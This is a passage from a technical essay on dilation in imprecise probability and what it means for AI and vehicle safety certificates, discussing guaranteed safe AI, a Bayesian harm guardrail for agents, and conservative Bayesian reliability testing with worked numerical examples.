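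A variation on Jack's trick shows why. Take the case that gave no dilation earlier, in which p has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. Three fair coin flips have eight equally likely results, so we can pick five of them to make an event of probability 5/8. Let G be the event that p is true and one of these five results occurs. The probability of G is 5/8 of the probability of p, which puts it between 0.4375 and 0.5625. Now flip a fourth coin. Someone who knows whether G occurred announces either "match", meaning that G occurred and the coin landed heads or that neither happened, or "no match". As in White's table, the probability of heads equals that of G after "match" and that of "not G" after "no match":

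| Probability of p | Probability of G | Heads after "match" | Heads after "no match" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.5625 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 |

Either announcement dilates the probability of heads from exactly 0.5 to the interval from 0.4375 to 0.5625. The method works for any interval. If p has a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with l + u at least 1, the conjunction of p and an independent event of probability 1/(l + u) has an interval centred on 1/2. If l + u is less than 1, we start from "not p" instead. We can approximate the required probability as closely as we like with fair coin flips, which is enough for dilation.

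Someone on White's side takes the example to show that no imprecision is harmless. On this view, even a modest range for p, based on real evidence, makes a fair coin's probability spread out in a way that Mark could foresee, so he should have had a single probability for p. Joyce calls the dilation of heads "entirely unavoidable on any view that allows imprecise probabilities", and he accepts it because he thinks the evidence often calls for imprecision. He takes the table to show only that anyone who is unsure about p will also be unsure about whatever is tied to p.

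The theorem also rules out a compromise. Topey mentions Scott Sturgeon's suggestion, which Sturgeon did not fully endorse, that the principle of indifference might replace an interval centred on a single value with that value, while other credences stay imprecise. This would give p a probability of 1/2 in White's original case. But here it would give G a probability of 1/2, which is possible only if p has a probability of exactly 0.8. Since coins can turn any interval into one centred on 1/2, an exception for such cases would end up removing all imprecision.

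Switching to Dempster's rule or the geometric rule does not help either, because each announcement has a probability of exactly 1/2 and the rules then give the same result. Assuming only that the coins are irrelevant to p, without full independence, does not help either. This weaker assumption makes the credal set larger, and as long as heads still has a probability of exactly 1/2, a larger set can only widen the intervals after the announcement.

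Those who insist on precision have to say which number Mark should use. Pedersen and Wheeler list the principle of indifference and the principle of maximum entropy among the methods that critics of dilation recommend. For a range of 0.7 to 0.9, maximum entropy selects 0.7, the value nearest to an even chance, while someone who treats the whole range evenly would choose the midpoint, 0.8. The announcement does not change Mark's credence in heads if he uses 0.8, but if he uses 0.7, his credence moves to 0.4375 or 0.5625, depending on the announcement. His evidence about p does not favour either number, but each would commit him to a definite view of what the announcement means.

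The theorem guarantees that some event dilates, but not that the event matters. Suppose the probability of harm is between 1% and 2%, so the probability of no harm is between 98% and 99%. Seven coin flips can define an event with probability 65/128, or about 50.8%. The probability that this event occurs without harm is then between about 49.8% and 50.3%. If an eighth coin is flipped and truthfully announced to "match" (heads if the event occurs without harm, tails otherwise), the probability of heads dilates from 50% to that same narrow range. An announcement of "no match" gives almost the same range. The probability of harm stays between 1% and 2% after either announcement, because the eighth coin is equally likely to match whether or not harm occurs. To avoid even this small dilation, the engineers would have to replace their range with a single figure that their evidence does not support.

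## Can dilation be avoided without giving up imprecise probabilities?

Engineers can keep a credal set and still stop a reading from widening the harm bound. If they use a density-ratio set, they don't need to change anything, because such a set never dilates. Dilation also doesn't occur if the evidence raises the probability of harm under every distribution in the set, or lowers it under every one. In the monitor example, nobody knows how colour relates to harm, so the engineers have to change the credal set they start with, the evidence they condition on, the updating rule or the quantity they calculate.

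### Widening the set in advance

Engineers can enlarge the credal set until it is rectangular, the condition that kept worst-case plans consistent. For the monitor, this means adding every combination of a probability of harm after green and a probability of harm after red, each between 0 and 2%. The extreme combinations are:

| Harm given green | Harm given red | Harm overall | In the original set? |
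|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 2% | 1% | Yes |
| 2% | 0 | 1% | Yes |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | No |

The interval for harm is now 0 to 2% both before and after the reading, so it does not dilate, but the engineers can never issue a certificate at 1.25%.

The method works for any finite partition whose results all have positive probability. In a rectangular set, a single distribution can give harm its largest conditional probability after every result. The upper bound on the probability of harm before the evidence is therefore at least a weighted average of the upper bounds after it. If none of the later bounds is lower than the earlier one, they must all equal it. The same argument applies to the lower bounds, so the interval cannot widen on every result.

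Epstein and Schneider (2003) proposed axioms about choice over time in *Recursive multiple-priors*. The central axiom, dynamic consistency, requires later choices to agree with earlier plans. They show that this axiom leads to rectangular sets and to conditioning each distribution by Bayes' rule, and they argue that it is intuitive in a wide range of situations.

However, the set that describes the evidence may not be rectangular. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, treat the members of such a set as a group of experts and add experts until they reach the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. In the monitor example, the original experts disagree about which colour accompanies harm. The added experts include one who expects a 2% chance of harm after either colour and one who expects no harm after either.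 Both are inconsistent with the logs, which show harm in exactly 1% of all runs. The enlarged set is useful for making consistent decisions, but it no longer describes what the engineers know.

The rectangular set raises the initial bound less when the engineers know more about the monitor. For the earlier monitor that shows green in 40% to 60% of harmful runs, the rectangular set for a single reading has a bound of about 1.20% from the start, so the certificate at 1.25% still holds. But if the engineers plan to take ten readings and the rate may change between them, every sequence of readings leads to a bound of 5.9%. The rectangular set must then start at 5.9%, so planning to collect more data raises today's bound even though the system hasn't changed.

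The protection also covers only the evidence the engineers planned for. The enlarged set is still imprecise, so by Seidenfeld and Wasserman's Theorem 2.4, adding suitable coin flips would make it dilate some other event.

Bastianello and colleagues note that rectangularity is both necessary and sufficient for dynamic consistency under the worst-case rule. Other decision rules don't require it. *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium* (Zierhut, 2019) studies markets in which people have incomplete preferences of a kind introduced by the economist Truman Bewley. Such people abandon a plan only if every distribution in their set favours the change. Zierhut finds that conditioning every distribution then guarantees consistent plans. An operator with these preferences who planned to deploy on either colour would still deploy after green, even though the interval for harm would widen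 to 0 to 2%, because the table with x = 0 favours deployment.

Zierhut also finds that in his model, maximum-likelihood updating, which selects distributions the same way as Dempster's rule, stops new information from creating new uncertainty. Like Dempster's rule, it makes no difference to the monitor.

### Keeping the earlier bound

A simpler response is to look at the monitor and still give 1% as the probability of harm. The philosopher Henry Kyburg's theory of probability supports this. It bases the probability of a single case on frequencies in the classes it belongs to. A run with a green reading belongs to the class of all runs, where harm occurs in exactly 1%, and to the class of green runs, where the frequency is somewhere between 0 and 2%.

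Kyburg preferred the more specific class when the two intervals conflict, meaning that neither contains the other. When one contains the other, as here, he used the more precise figure. If green instead appeared in 60% to 90% of harmful runs, the interval for green runs would be 1.20% to 1.79%. This excludes 1%, so Kyburg would use the new interval. So he would update on evidence that shifts the interval but not on evidence that only widens it.

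Isaac Levi, who disputed the point with Kyburg in the 1970s, held that someone who accepts new evidence must condition on it. On his view, an engineer who knows that the monitor shows green should move to the interval from 0 to 2%, and ignorance about the wiring is no reason to treat the colour as irrelevant.

A simple case supports Levi's objection. Suppose the engineers know that the wiring has only two possible forms, one with all harmful runs red (x = 0) and one with all harmful runs green (x = 1%). After a green reading, the probability of harm is 0 under the first form and 2% under the second. A probability of exactly 1% is correct only if the two forms are equally probable. An engineer who keeps the 1% figure therefore acts as if they were equally probable, an opinion the engineer declined to give before the reading.

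Levi allowed people to give up evidence they had accepted. Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, build on his idea that people can be certain of their present beliefs and still correct them later. They call an agent "Levi-neutral" towards a piece of evidence if the agent removes it from their beliefs and returns to the earlier credal set. In the monitor example, this brings the interval back to exactly 1%. But Levi thought that giving up a belief needs its own justification. A faulty display would be a reason to stop believing that the monitor showed green, but an inconveniently wide interval would not.

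If the evidence was relevant, keeping the earlier bound can be dangerous. The worst-case argument for ignoring evidence supports only decisions that treat both colours alike. If the operator runs the system only on green but still quotes 1%, the quoted bound implies at most 50 harmful runs in 5,000, while the records are consistent with up to 100. An operator who keeps the earlier bound therefore must not use the reading to decide which runs go ahead.

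### Describing the evidence more coarsely

Engineers can condition on a less detailed description of a reading, which is an option between using it in full and ignoring it. If the monitor can show only two colours, the one less detailed description is "the monitor showed something", which leaves the harm bound at 1%. A monitor with more possible readings gives them more descriptions to choose from.

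Suppose that the screen shows a green or red shape, which may be a circle or a square. Each of the four combinations appears in 25% of runs. The engineers have matched colours to harm and found that harm occurs in 0.8% of green runs and 1.2% of red ones, which gives 1% overall. Nobody has matched shapes to harm. All the harmful green runs could show circles, or none could, so the probability of harm after a green circle lies between 0 and 0.8% × 2 = 1.6%. The other combinations work in the same way:

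| Evidence used | Probability of harm | Certificate at 1.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Green circle or green square | 0 to 1.6% | Fails |
| Red circle or red square | 0 to 2.4% | Fails |
| Green | 0.8% | Holds |
| Red | 1.2% | Holds |

Every full reading dilates the bound, but learning only the colour does not, whichever colour it is. Coarsening works here because the engineers know how colour relates to harm, and all the imprecision comes from shape. More generally, for a closed and convex set of distributions, coarsening prevents dilation if at least one of the merged results raises the probability of harm under every distribution in the set, or lowers it under every one.

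The drawback is that 0.8% is an average over circles and squares. If circles account for all the harm in green runs, a green circle has twice that probability of harm. Using the coarse description also requires someone who sees the shape to ignore it, which conflicts with the principle of total evidence, the requirement to use everything one knows. Engineers can avoid this conflict by designing the display to show only colour, but they would still need to justify not collecting the extra detail.

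Engineers have to choose the coarse description before they see the reading. For the earlier monitor with 100 equally likely readings, any single reading raises the harm bound to 100%. If they learn only that the reading was between 1 and 90, the bound is 1% / 90% = 1.11%, and the certificate holds. If they learn only that it was between 91 and 100, the bound is 10%.

Now suppose that an operator sees the exact reading first. The operator reports "between 1 and 90" after a reading from 1 to 10, and "between 11 and 100" after any other reading. Each report is true, and each range covers 90% of runs, so the operator always quotes 1.11% and the certificate always holds. But the operator reports "between 1 and 90" in only a tenth of runs, and those could include every harmful one, so the correct bound after that report is 10%, nine times the quoted figure.

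The calculation of 1.11% assumes the operator gives the same report after every reading from 1 to 90. This is the protocol problem from the auditor example. A fixed rule for grouping readings solves it, provided the operator cannot change the groups after seeing which one would save the certificate.

### Procedures that narrow the interval

Caprio and Seidenfeld study the opposite of dilation by asking which procedures narrow an interval. They call this narrowing "constriction". The term covers what earlier sections called "contraction", as well as narrowing by procedures that use no new evidence.

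They extend an earlier finding that, under the generalized Bayes rule, no experiment can narrow the interval after every result. This holds for any experiment with finitely many possible results. It also holds for experiments with infinitely many possible results if the set of possible probabilities for the event includes its end points.

The remaining case allows an exception. In Caprio and Seidenfeld's example, an event can have any probability strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. An experiment has infinitely many possible results, one for each fraction in that range, and each result removes all the imprecision by moving the event's probability to that fraction under every distribution. But some of these fractions are arbitrarily close to 0.4 or 0.6, so nobody could have named a narrower interval in advance. Another exception arises if the probabilities of infinitely many separate outcomes need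 not add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Learning which whole number an experiment produced can then move an event's probability from anywhere between 0 and 1 to exactly 1/2, whatever the number is. Neither exception applies to a monitor with finitely many possible readings.

Caprio and Seidenfeld conclude that, for ordinary countable partitions, at least one result must fail to narrow the interval. In their commentary, they also claim that no result can narrow it, which does not follow. In the earlier self-test example, a report of no fault narrows the probability of harm from between 0.5% and 1% to exactly 0.5%.

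Caprio and Seidenfeld also claim, incorrectly, that under the geometric rule at least one possible result always fails to narrow the interval. In the poll with missing answers, the geometric rule narrows the interval for Clinton's support from 30–70% to 33–67% whichever party the respondent names. Their proof takes the distribution that gave the lower bound before the evidence, and assumes that the new lower bound never exceeds that distribution's conditional probability. This is true by definition for the generalized Bayes rule, but may not be for the geometric rule. They later repeat the theorem that the geometric rule contracts whenever Dempster's rule dilates on two results, which contradicts their claim.

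Narrowing without evidence is much easier, since anyone can replace a credal set with one of its members. Caprio and Seidenfeld prove that choosing a mixture that gives positive weight to every extreme member narrows the interval for every event. The theorem needs an exception for events on which all the members agree, because their probabilities are already exact. Maximum entropy is one of their examples of such a procedure. In the monitor example, it selects the independent table, which saves the certificate only because the engineers have assumed independence without evidence and given up the credal set.

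Another procedure is a model of consensus from the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions. Suppose that, after a green reading, one expert puts harm at 0 and another puts it at 2%. Each gives 70% of the weight to their own opinion and 30% to the other's:

| Round | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2% |
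| 1 | 0.60% | 1.40% |
| 2 | 0.84% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.94% | 1.06% |

After two rounds, the highest opinion is below 1.25%, and the opinions eventually meet at 1%, even though the experts have run no tests and learned nothing about the wiring. The result also depends on the weights. If the first expert gives the second 10% of the weight and the second gives the first 70%, they converge on 0.25%. If they swap weights, they converge on 1.75%, and the certificate fails. The extra precision is justified only if the weights reflect good evidence about which expert understands the monitor.

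Caprio and Seidenfeld contrast this with Robert Aumann's model of agreement, in which people share their probabilities and condition on what they hear. Because they use Bayes' rule, their consensus cannot always fall strictly inside the range of their original opinions.

Another family of rules, Gärdenfors' generalized imaging, applies to belief functions. When evidence rules out some outcomes, imaging moves their mass to outcomes that remain possible, according to a transfer function that the user chooses. In the auditor example, if the auditor names a, the engineers could move the mass on "no harm and b" to "no harm and a", and the uncertain 1% to "harm and a". The probability of harm then stays at exactly 1%, and the same treatment works after b. But this precision comes from the engineers' choice of transfer function, which assumes that the auditor's report reveals nothing about harm.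 Moving the mass on "no harm and b" to "harm and a" instead would raise the probability of harm to 50.5%.

Finally, Caprio and Seidenfeld study intentional forgetting, which means returning to the credal set from before the evidence. Under the generalized Bayes rule, if a result has widened the interval at both ends, forgetting it narrows the interval again, but this narrowing gives no reason to forget. A better reason is that the data may no longer describe the present. That reason applies to the examples they cite, which are statistical methods that discard old data when the environment appears to have changed and machine-learning methods that gradually reduce the weight of old data.

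### Counting the results that did not occur

The infra-Bayesian update changes how the wide interval affects decisions without changing the interval itself. Vanessa Kosoy and a coauthor who writes as Diffractor developed infra-Bayesianism as a theory of learning for agents whose environment is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an equivalent updating rule in 1993.

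The operator of the monitor plans to deploy on either colour but changes course after seeing green, because conditioning discards what happens in red runs. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps that information. For each distribution p in the credal set, it records two things after a result B:

- the probabilities that p gives to outcomes within B, without rescaling them to add up to 1
- the expected utility that p gives to all the other results, under the plan for those results

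The score of an act is its smallest total over the credal set, where the total adds the act's payoff within B to the utility from the other results. In the deployment example, deploying gains 1 unit and harm costs 80. After green, the totals are:

| x | Green part if deployed | Red part, as planned | Total if deployed on green | Total if declined on green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
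| 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1% | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Deploying has a worst case of 0.2 and declining has a worst case of −0.3, so the operator deploys, as planned. An operator who follows the ordinary worst-case rule considers only the green part, so they decline. Including the red part changes the decision because a table that puts more harm in green runs puts less in red ones.

The full rule also rescales the scores. Put all utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and write h for the smallest expected utility over the credal set. Let f be the utility of an act if B occurs, and g the utility that the plan gives if B does not occur. The updated score of f is

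[h(f on B, g elsewhere) − h(0 on B, g elsewhere)] / [h(1 on B, g elsewhere) − h(0 on B, g elsewhere)]

The formula's denominator must be positive. The subtraction and division do not change which act scores highest. If the credal set has only one member, g cancels out and the formula reduces to ordinary conditional expectation. In a larger set, the distribution that gives the smallest value may depend on g, so g can affect the result.

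Two familiar rules are special cases of the formula. Suppose f equals 1 if an event A occurs and 0 otherwise, so that its score serves as a lower probability. If g is 0, the formula becomes L(A and B) / L(B), which is the geometric rule. If g is 1, it gives the lower probability from Dempster's rule. In the auditor example, subtracting the score of "no harm" from 1 gives a figure for harm. On the same evidence, that figure is zero if g, the value placed on the unreported alternative, is 0, and 1.98% if g is 1.

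The monitor example shows even more clearly why nobody should read these scores as bounds on harm. Let f equal 1 for a run without harm. After green, the score is 98% whether g is 0 or 1, which matches the ordinary harm bound of 2%. But suppose the operator also wants to avoid harm in red runs, so that g is 1 for a red run without harm and 0 for a red run with harm. The expected utility across both colours is then exactly 99%. The smallest contribution from red runs alone is 49%, when all the harmful runs are red. If every green run were perfectly safe, the worst case across both colours would still be 99%. The score is therefore

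(99% − 49%) / (99% − 49%) = 100%

Subtracting this from 1 gives zero for harm, although up to 2% of green runs may be harmful. The score measures the share of the value at stake after green that the operator can still guarantee, given what red runs may contribute. Making green runs safer would not improve the worst case, because all the harm might be in red runs.

The rule therefore keeps plans consistent, but its output depends on the operator's goals. Two operators with the same credal set and the same reading can get different scores because they care about different things in the runs that did not occur. If asked how often green runs cause harm, both would have to report the ordinary interval, 0 to 2%.

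Strong concern for the other results can also make the update unstable. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, an informal introduction to the theory, simulates a person who has two priors for the location of a phone and is searching for it in the dark. When g is 0, a blinking light shifts weight towards the prior that predicted it better. When g is 1, the prior that predicted the light badly gains a lot of weight instead. The essay suggests that this caution may suit settings where a mistake would be catastrophic, but warns that it makes updates extremely sensitive to outliers.

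## What does dilation mean for a safety certificate that is recomputed as data arrive?

A developer who recomputes a safety certificate as data arrive needs a harm bound for every result that might come in, whereas a certificate issued once, before any observation, needs only one. The developer also needs a policy for what to do when one of these bounds passes the threshold. Some AI safety proposals would put developers in this position because they involve repeatedly checking a bound on harm while a system operates.

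### Guaranteed safe AI

One such proposal is guaranteed safe AI, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces either a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the road, the weather and other road users, and the specification would include rules about collisions and lawful driving. Monitors in the car would check that the model's assumptions still held, and a backup system would take over if they did not.

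Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give a strong guarantee, because testers may miss serious failures and conditions may change after the tests. They rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to check. A certificate's harm bound belongs at level 9, where the true probability of failure is no higher than the verifier's figure if the world model is right.

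World models often have to cover things whose probabilities nobody knows, such as how people will behave. For these, the proposal suggests listing possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check all of them. Under the formal definition, a world model can assign to each state and action a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. According to a footnote, this set may be a credal set.

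The monitor example fits this definition. The observation is the colour, the next state is harm or no harm, and the set contains one table for each value of x. A perfect verifier would report a harm bound of 1% before the observation and 2% after it. More computing time should make a verifier's estimate more accurate when the model stays the same. But new data change the model, so the bound can rise even if the verifier makes no mistakes. The definition does not say which rule to use for updating a set of distributions.

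Allowing for errors in the world model can also cause dilation. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that provably meets its specification in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With ε = 0.01% and 100 steps, the probability of a violation is at most about 1.0%, which satisfies a certificate with a 1.25% limit. But this allowance is a form of contamination. If the errors could depend in any way on a fair coin flip, seeing the coin would raise the bound to about 1.97%, whether it landed heads or tails.

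### A harm bound for every action

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024; published at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues work on the verifier, which would run before each action and block it if the bound on harm was too high. They call it an open question whether and how the wider programme can succeed.

They explain the idea with a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data equally well. One unknown member has the correct theory, so the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is a safe upper bound. Since theories usually differ in plausibility, the verifier uses Bayes' rule to weight each one in proportion to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the data. The prior over theories is a single precise distribution. The method resembles a credal set only when it takes the worst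 case over some of the theories.

When observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, the verifier finds the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, this bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm from some point onwards, provided the true theory is on the list with positive prior weight. This is because enough data will give the true theory the largest weight. Any theory with a larger product must then have less weight, so its probability of harm must be higher. The theorem does not specify how much data this takes.

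Observations are not independent when an agent chooses its own actions, and the true theory may then never come to dominate. However, its weight is unlikely to collapse. For any δ, the probability that it ever falls below δ times its prior value is at most δ. The verifier can therefore use a different rule, which ranks the theories from heaviest to lightest and keeps each one that satisfies

weight of the theory ≥ α × (its own weight + the weights of all theories ranked above it)

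The bound is the highest probability of harm under any of the kept theories. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound never falls below the true probability of harm for any action.

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules in a simulated game. An agent chooses one of ten levers each turn, for up to 25 turns. Each lever gives a random reward, but a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. The average rewards depend on a hidden string of ten 0s and 1s, so there are 1,024 theories, all with equal prior weights. A guardrail blocks every lever whose bound on the probability of an explosion exceeds a chosen limit.

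With α near 1, the guardrail blocked few levers and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it blocked almost all of them, so both explosions and rewards were rare. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages the probability of harm over all the theories. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions the game violates, was about as cautious as the other rule with a low α.

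The theorem covers only small, cautious values of α. Each theory starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.1%, and a 90% guarantee requires α below about 0.01%. With larger values, the bound still reached the true probability of harm more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly on the safer levers. On levers with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually gave an underestimate.

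### A jump on either result

A precise prior might seem to rule out anything like dilation, since the averaging law applies to it. The law does apply to the probability of harm averaged over all the theories. But the bound is a maximum over the theories that pass the selection rule, and the data can change which theories pass. The following example, which does not come from the paper, has three theories and a test with two possible results:

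| | Prior weight | Probability of harm | Probability of a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 90% | 0 | 50% |
| Theory 2 | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Theory 3 | 5% | 50% | 0 |

Let α be 0.08. Before the test, the rule keeps the second-ranked theory only if its weight is at least 7.6% (8% of 95%), and the third-ranked theory only if its weight is at least 8%. Theories 2 and 3 have 5% each, so the rule keeps only theory 1 and the bound is 0. A positive test rules out theory 3 and doubles the weight of theory 2 to 10%, while theory 1 stays at 90%. The rule now keeps theory 2 as well, and the bound rises to 50%. A negative test rules out theory 2 instead, so the rule keeps theory 3 and the bound again rises to 50%. The averaged probability of harm is 5% before the test and after either result.

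Whatever the test shows, the kept theories' predictions widen from exactly 0 to a range of 0 to 50%. This has the form of dilation, but the cause is different. The test brings in a theory that the rule had left out, whereas in the monitor example, conditioning changes the probabilities given by distributions already in the set.

The initial bound of 0 was misleading. From the start there was a 10% chance that the probability of harm was 50%, but the rule was applied to the two dangerous theories separately, and neither passed. If they had been described as a single theory that gave the test even odds, its weight of 10% would have passed, and the bound would have been 50% before and after the test. So the bound depends on how finely the theories divide the same possibilities.

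This does not contradict the theorem, whose guarantee covers theories 2 and 3 only if α is below 5%. Any theory the theorem covers has a prior weight above α, so it satisfies the rule at the start. If α is small enough for the theorem to cover all three theories, the bound starts at 50% and the first test cannot raise it.

The bound can still jump later. Suppose the three theories start with equal weights and α is 0.02, so the bound is correct with probability at least 93% whichever theory is true. Six readings then arrive, each twice as probable under theory 1 as under the other two. The weights are now in the ratio 64 to 1 to 1, so theories 2 and 3 have about 1.5% each. The rule drops both, and the bound falls from 50% to 0. The test then raises the weight of one of them to 1/33, or about 3%, so the rule restores it and the bound returns to 50%, whichever result the test gives.

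The bound from the rule for independent data can also jump. In the original example, the rule selects theory 2 or 3 from the start, so the bound is always 50%. But if theory 1 predicts harm with probability 3%, its weight times its probability of harm is 2.7%, slightly more than the 2.5% for each of the others, so the rule selects theory 1 and the bound is 3%. After either result, the product for the remaining dangerous theory is 5%, so the rule selects that theory and the bound rises to 50%.

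### When a perfect record weakens the claim

Researchers who assess self-driving cars already calculate worst cases over sets of priors. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) does this with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor who cannot justify a complete prior for the failure rate states only a few facts about it, such as 90% confidence that the rate meets an engineering target. The method updates every prior that fits those facts and reports the lowest resulting confidence that the rate is acceptable.

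This is the generalized Bayes rule applied to a credal set of priors, so it is close to the kind of certificate discussed here, but it bounds the probability that the failure rate is too high rather than the probability of harm on the next run. The published calculations are illustrations with assumed priors and do not certify any particular vehicle.

In the simplest case, favorable evidence strengthens the safety claim. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a vehicle is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues find that 69 million miles without a fatality would then support 95% confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers.

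The result can be different when the vehicle moves from city A to city B. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that the fatality rate in B is no higher than in A. The formula in the paper gives the following confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers in B, before it has driven there at all:

| Fatality-free miles in A | Lowest confidence for B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% |
| 69 million | 93.9% |
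| 1 billion | 98.8% |
| 10 billion | 96.8% |
| 20 billion | 91.0% |
| 50 billion | 28% |

The 1% doubt allows for the possibility that A is almost perfectly safe and B is dangerous. The longer the record in A grows, the better this possibility explains it compared with the alternative that both cities only just meet the target. Zhao and colleagues call such a record "too good to be true".

At these rates the reversal has little practical importance, because confidence falls below 95% only after about 14 billion miles, roughly 700 times the 20 million that Waymo had driven when the paper appeared. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example with no reversal over the range it examines. For a vehicle with 200 failure-free scenarios in a new environment, confidence rises from 84.4% to about 89.9% as the number of failure-free scenarios in the old environment increases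 from 0 to 1,000.

A reversal comes much sooner when test results may be correlated. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for one failure making the next more likely. In the extreme case, software either passes every test in a series or fails every one, so passing 100,000 tests is no better evidence than passing the first.

In their baseline example, an assessor is 75% confident that software fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. The table applies their theorem with an illustrative 1% prior probability of positive correlation. In the last column, the assessor is instead 75% confident that the software has no faults.

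| Tests without failure | Tests independent | 1% chance of correlation | 1% chance of correlation, possibly no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| 200,000 | Over 99.9% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 34% | 98.7% |

Software that fails once in 100,000 uses on average, with independent failures, would probably fail at least once in 500,000 tests. Software with a worse failure rate but perfectly clustered failures would almost certainly pass them all. A very long perfect record is therefore evidence that the software is the worse kind. If the software may have no faults, that possibility explains a perfect record of any length, and confidence no longer falls as the record grows.

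Once confidence has passed its peak, further testing causes dilation. After 200,000 tests without failure, the probability that the failure rate is too high lies between 0 and 9.0%. If the next 100,000 tests also pass, the range widens to between 0 and 21%. If any of them fails, it widens to between 0 and 100%. The 100% comes from a prior that placed all of its 75% confidence on a failure rate of zero, which a single failure disproves.

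The pessimistic explanation is plausible. Salako and Zhao point out that the test cases may have been too easy, or that the procedure for judging results may have missed some failures. They also find that a few early failures can help. In their self-driving example, where the failure rate cannot be exactly zero, confidence can approach 100% when a few failures are followed by a long enough run of successes, because perfectly clustered failures would have continued.

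### Planning before the test

Engineers can calculate the harm bound for every possible result before they run a test, since they need only the credal set and the list of results. The test might strengthen the certificate if some result would lower the bound. But if every result would raise it, the test cannot help by itself, and the engineers can look for the missing information instead.

In the monitor example, the engineers don't know how colour relates to harm. Suppose they match 80 of the 100 harmful runs in 10,000 to their colours and find 40 green and 40 red. Between 40 and 60 of the 100 harmful runs were then green, so the probability of harm after either colour is between 0.8% and 1.2%. Seeing either colour still dilates the bound, but a certificate at 1.25% now holds after both. Making the credal set rectangular would prevent dilation, but only by raising the bound in advance.

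They also need to fix the credal set, the updating rule and the description of the evidence before the test, because a developer who chooses them afterwards can choose the answer. In the auditor example, switching from the generalized Bayes rule to the geometric rule changes the harm bound from 1.98% to 0. In the three-theory example, α gives a developer the same freedom:

| α | Bound before the test | Bound after either result |
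|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.08 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The developer should also fix the number of tests in advance. Suppose the possibly correlated software must reach 95% confidence. If no test fails, it meets that requirement after about 24,400 tests and stops meeting it after about 137,000. A developer who planned 50,000 tests can report 97.5% confidence, but one who ran 200,000 cannot leave out the last 150,000 to report the same figure.

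Engineers can fix these choices and still revise the credal set when they learn something new about the system. If they publish the bounds from both the old set and the new one, readers can separate the effect of the data from the effect of the changed assumptions.

### Reporting two bounds

A recomputed certificate should give the bound for the whole plan alongside the bound for the observed result. If an operator deploys the monitored system on both colours, the probability of harm is 1% over all runs and at most 2% on a green run. An insurer that covers every run needs the 1% figure, while someone exposed only to green runs needs the 2% bound. The 1% figure still holds after a green reading, but only while the operator treats both colours alike.

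The certificate should also include the number of runs or actions each bound covers. In Bengio and colleagues' game, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed frequent explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action. The probability of an explosion is about 93% over 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk.

### When should a rise suspend the certificate?

There are three arguments for suspending the certificate. First, if it puts the probability of harm on this run below 1.25%, and the bound for this run is now 2%, the engineers can no longer support that claim, even if they expected the rise. Second, the danger may be real, since the records do not rule it out. Third, if developers could keep a certificate whenever they judged that nothing alarming had happened, they would have an excuse for ignoring almost any bad result.

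However, the engineers knew before the reading that either colour would raise the bound to 2%. If that is a good reason to suspend deployment after the reading, it was an equally good reason beforehand, when the certificate was valid. Automatic suspension would also let irrelevant evidence cancel a certificate, as two coin flips would in the earlier contamination example. Developers would then have a reason to avoid monitoring their systems, like the operator who pays to keep the display covered.

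These arguments mostly concern different claims. Seeing green does not weaken the certificate for deployment on both colours, so deployment on that plan can continue. It does remove support for a certificate about green runs in particular, so anything that depends on such a certificate should stop. The calculation made before the test can help to decide what to do:

| Which results would take the bound past the threshold? | Response |
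|---|---|
| All of them | Keep the certificate for the whole plan, withdraw it for individual results and look for the missing information |
| Only some of them | Suspend after those results |
| The actual result was not on the list | Suspend until engineers have revised the credal set |

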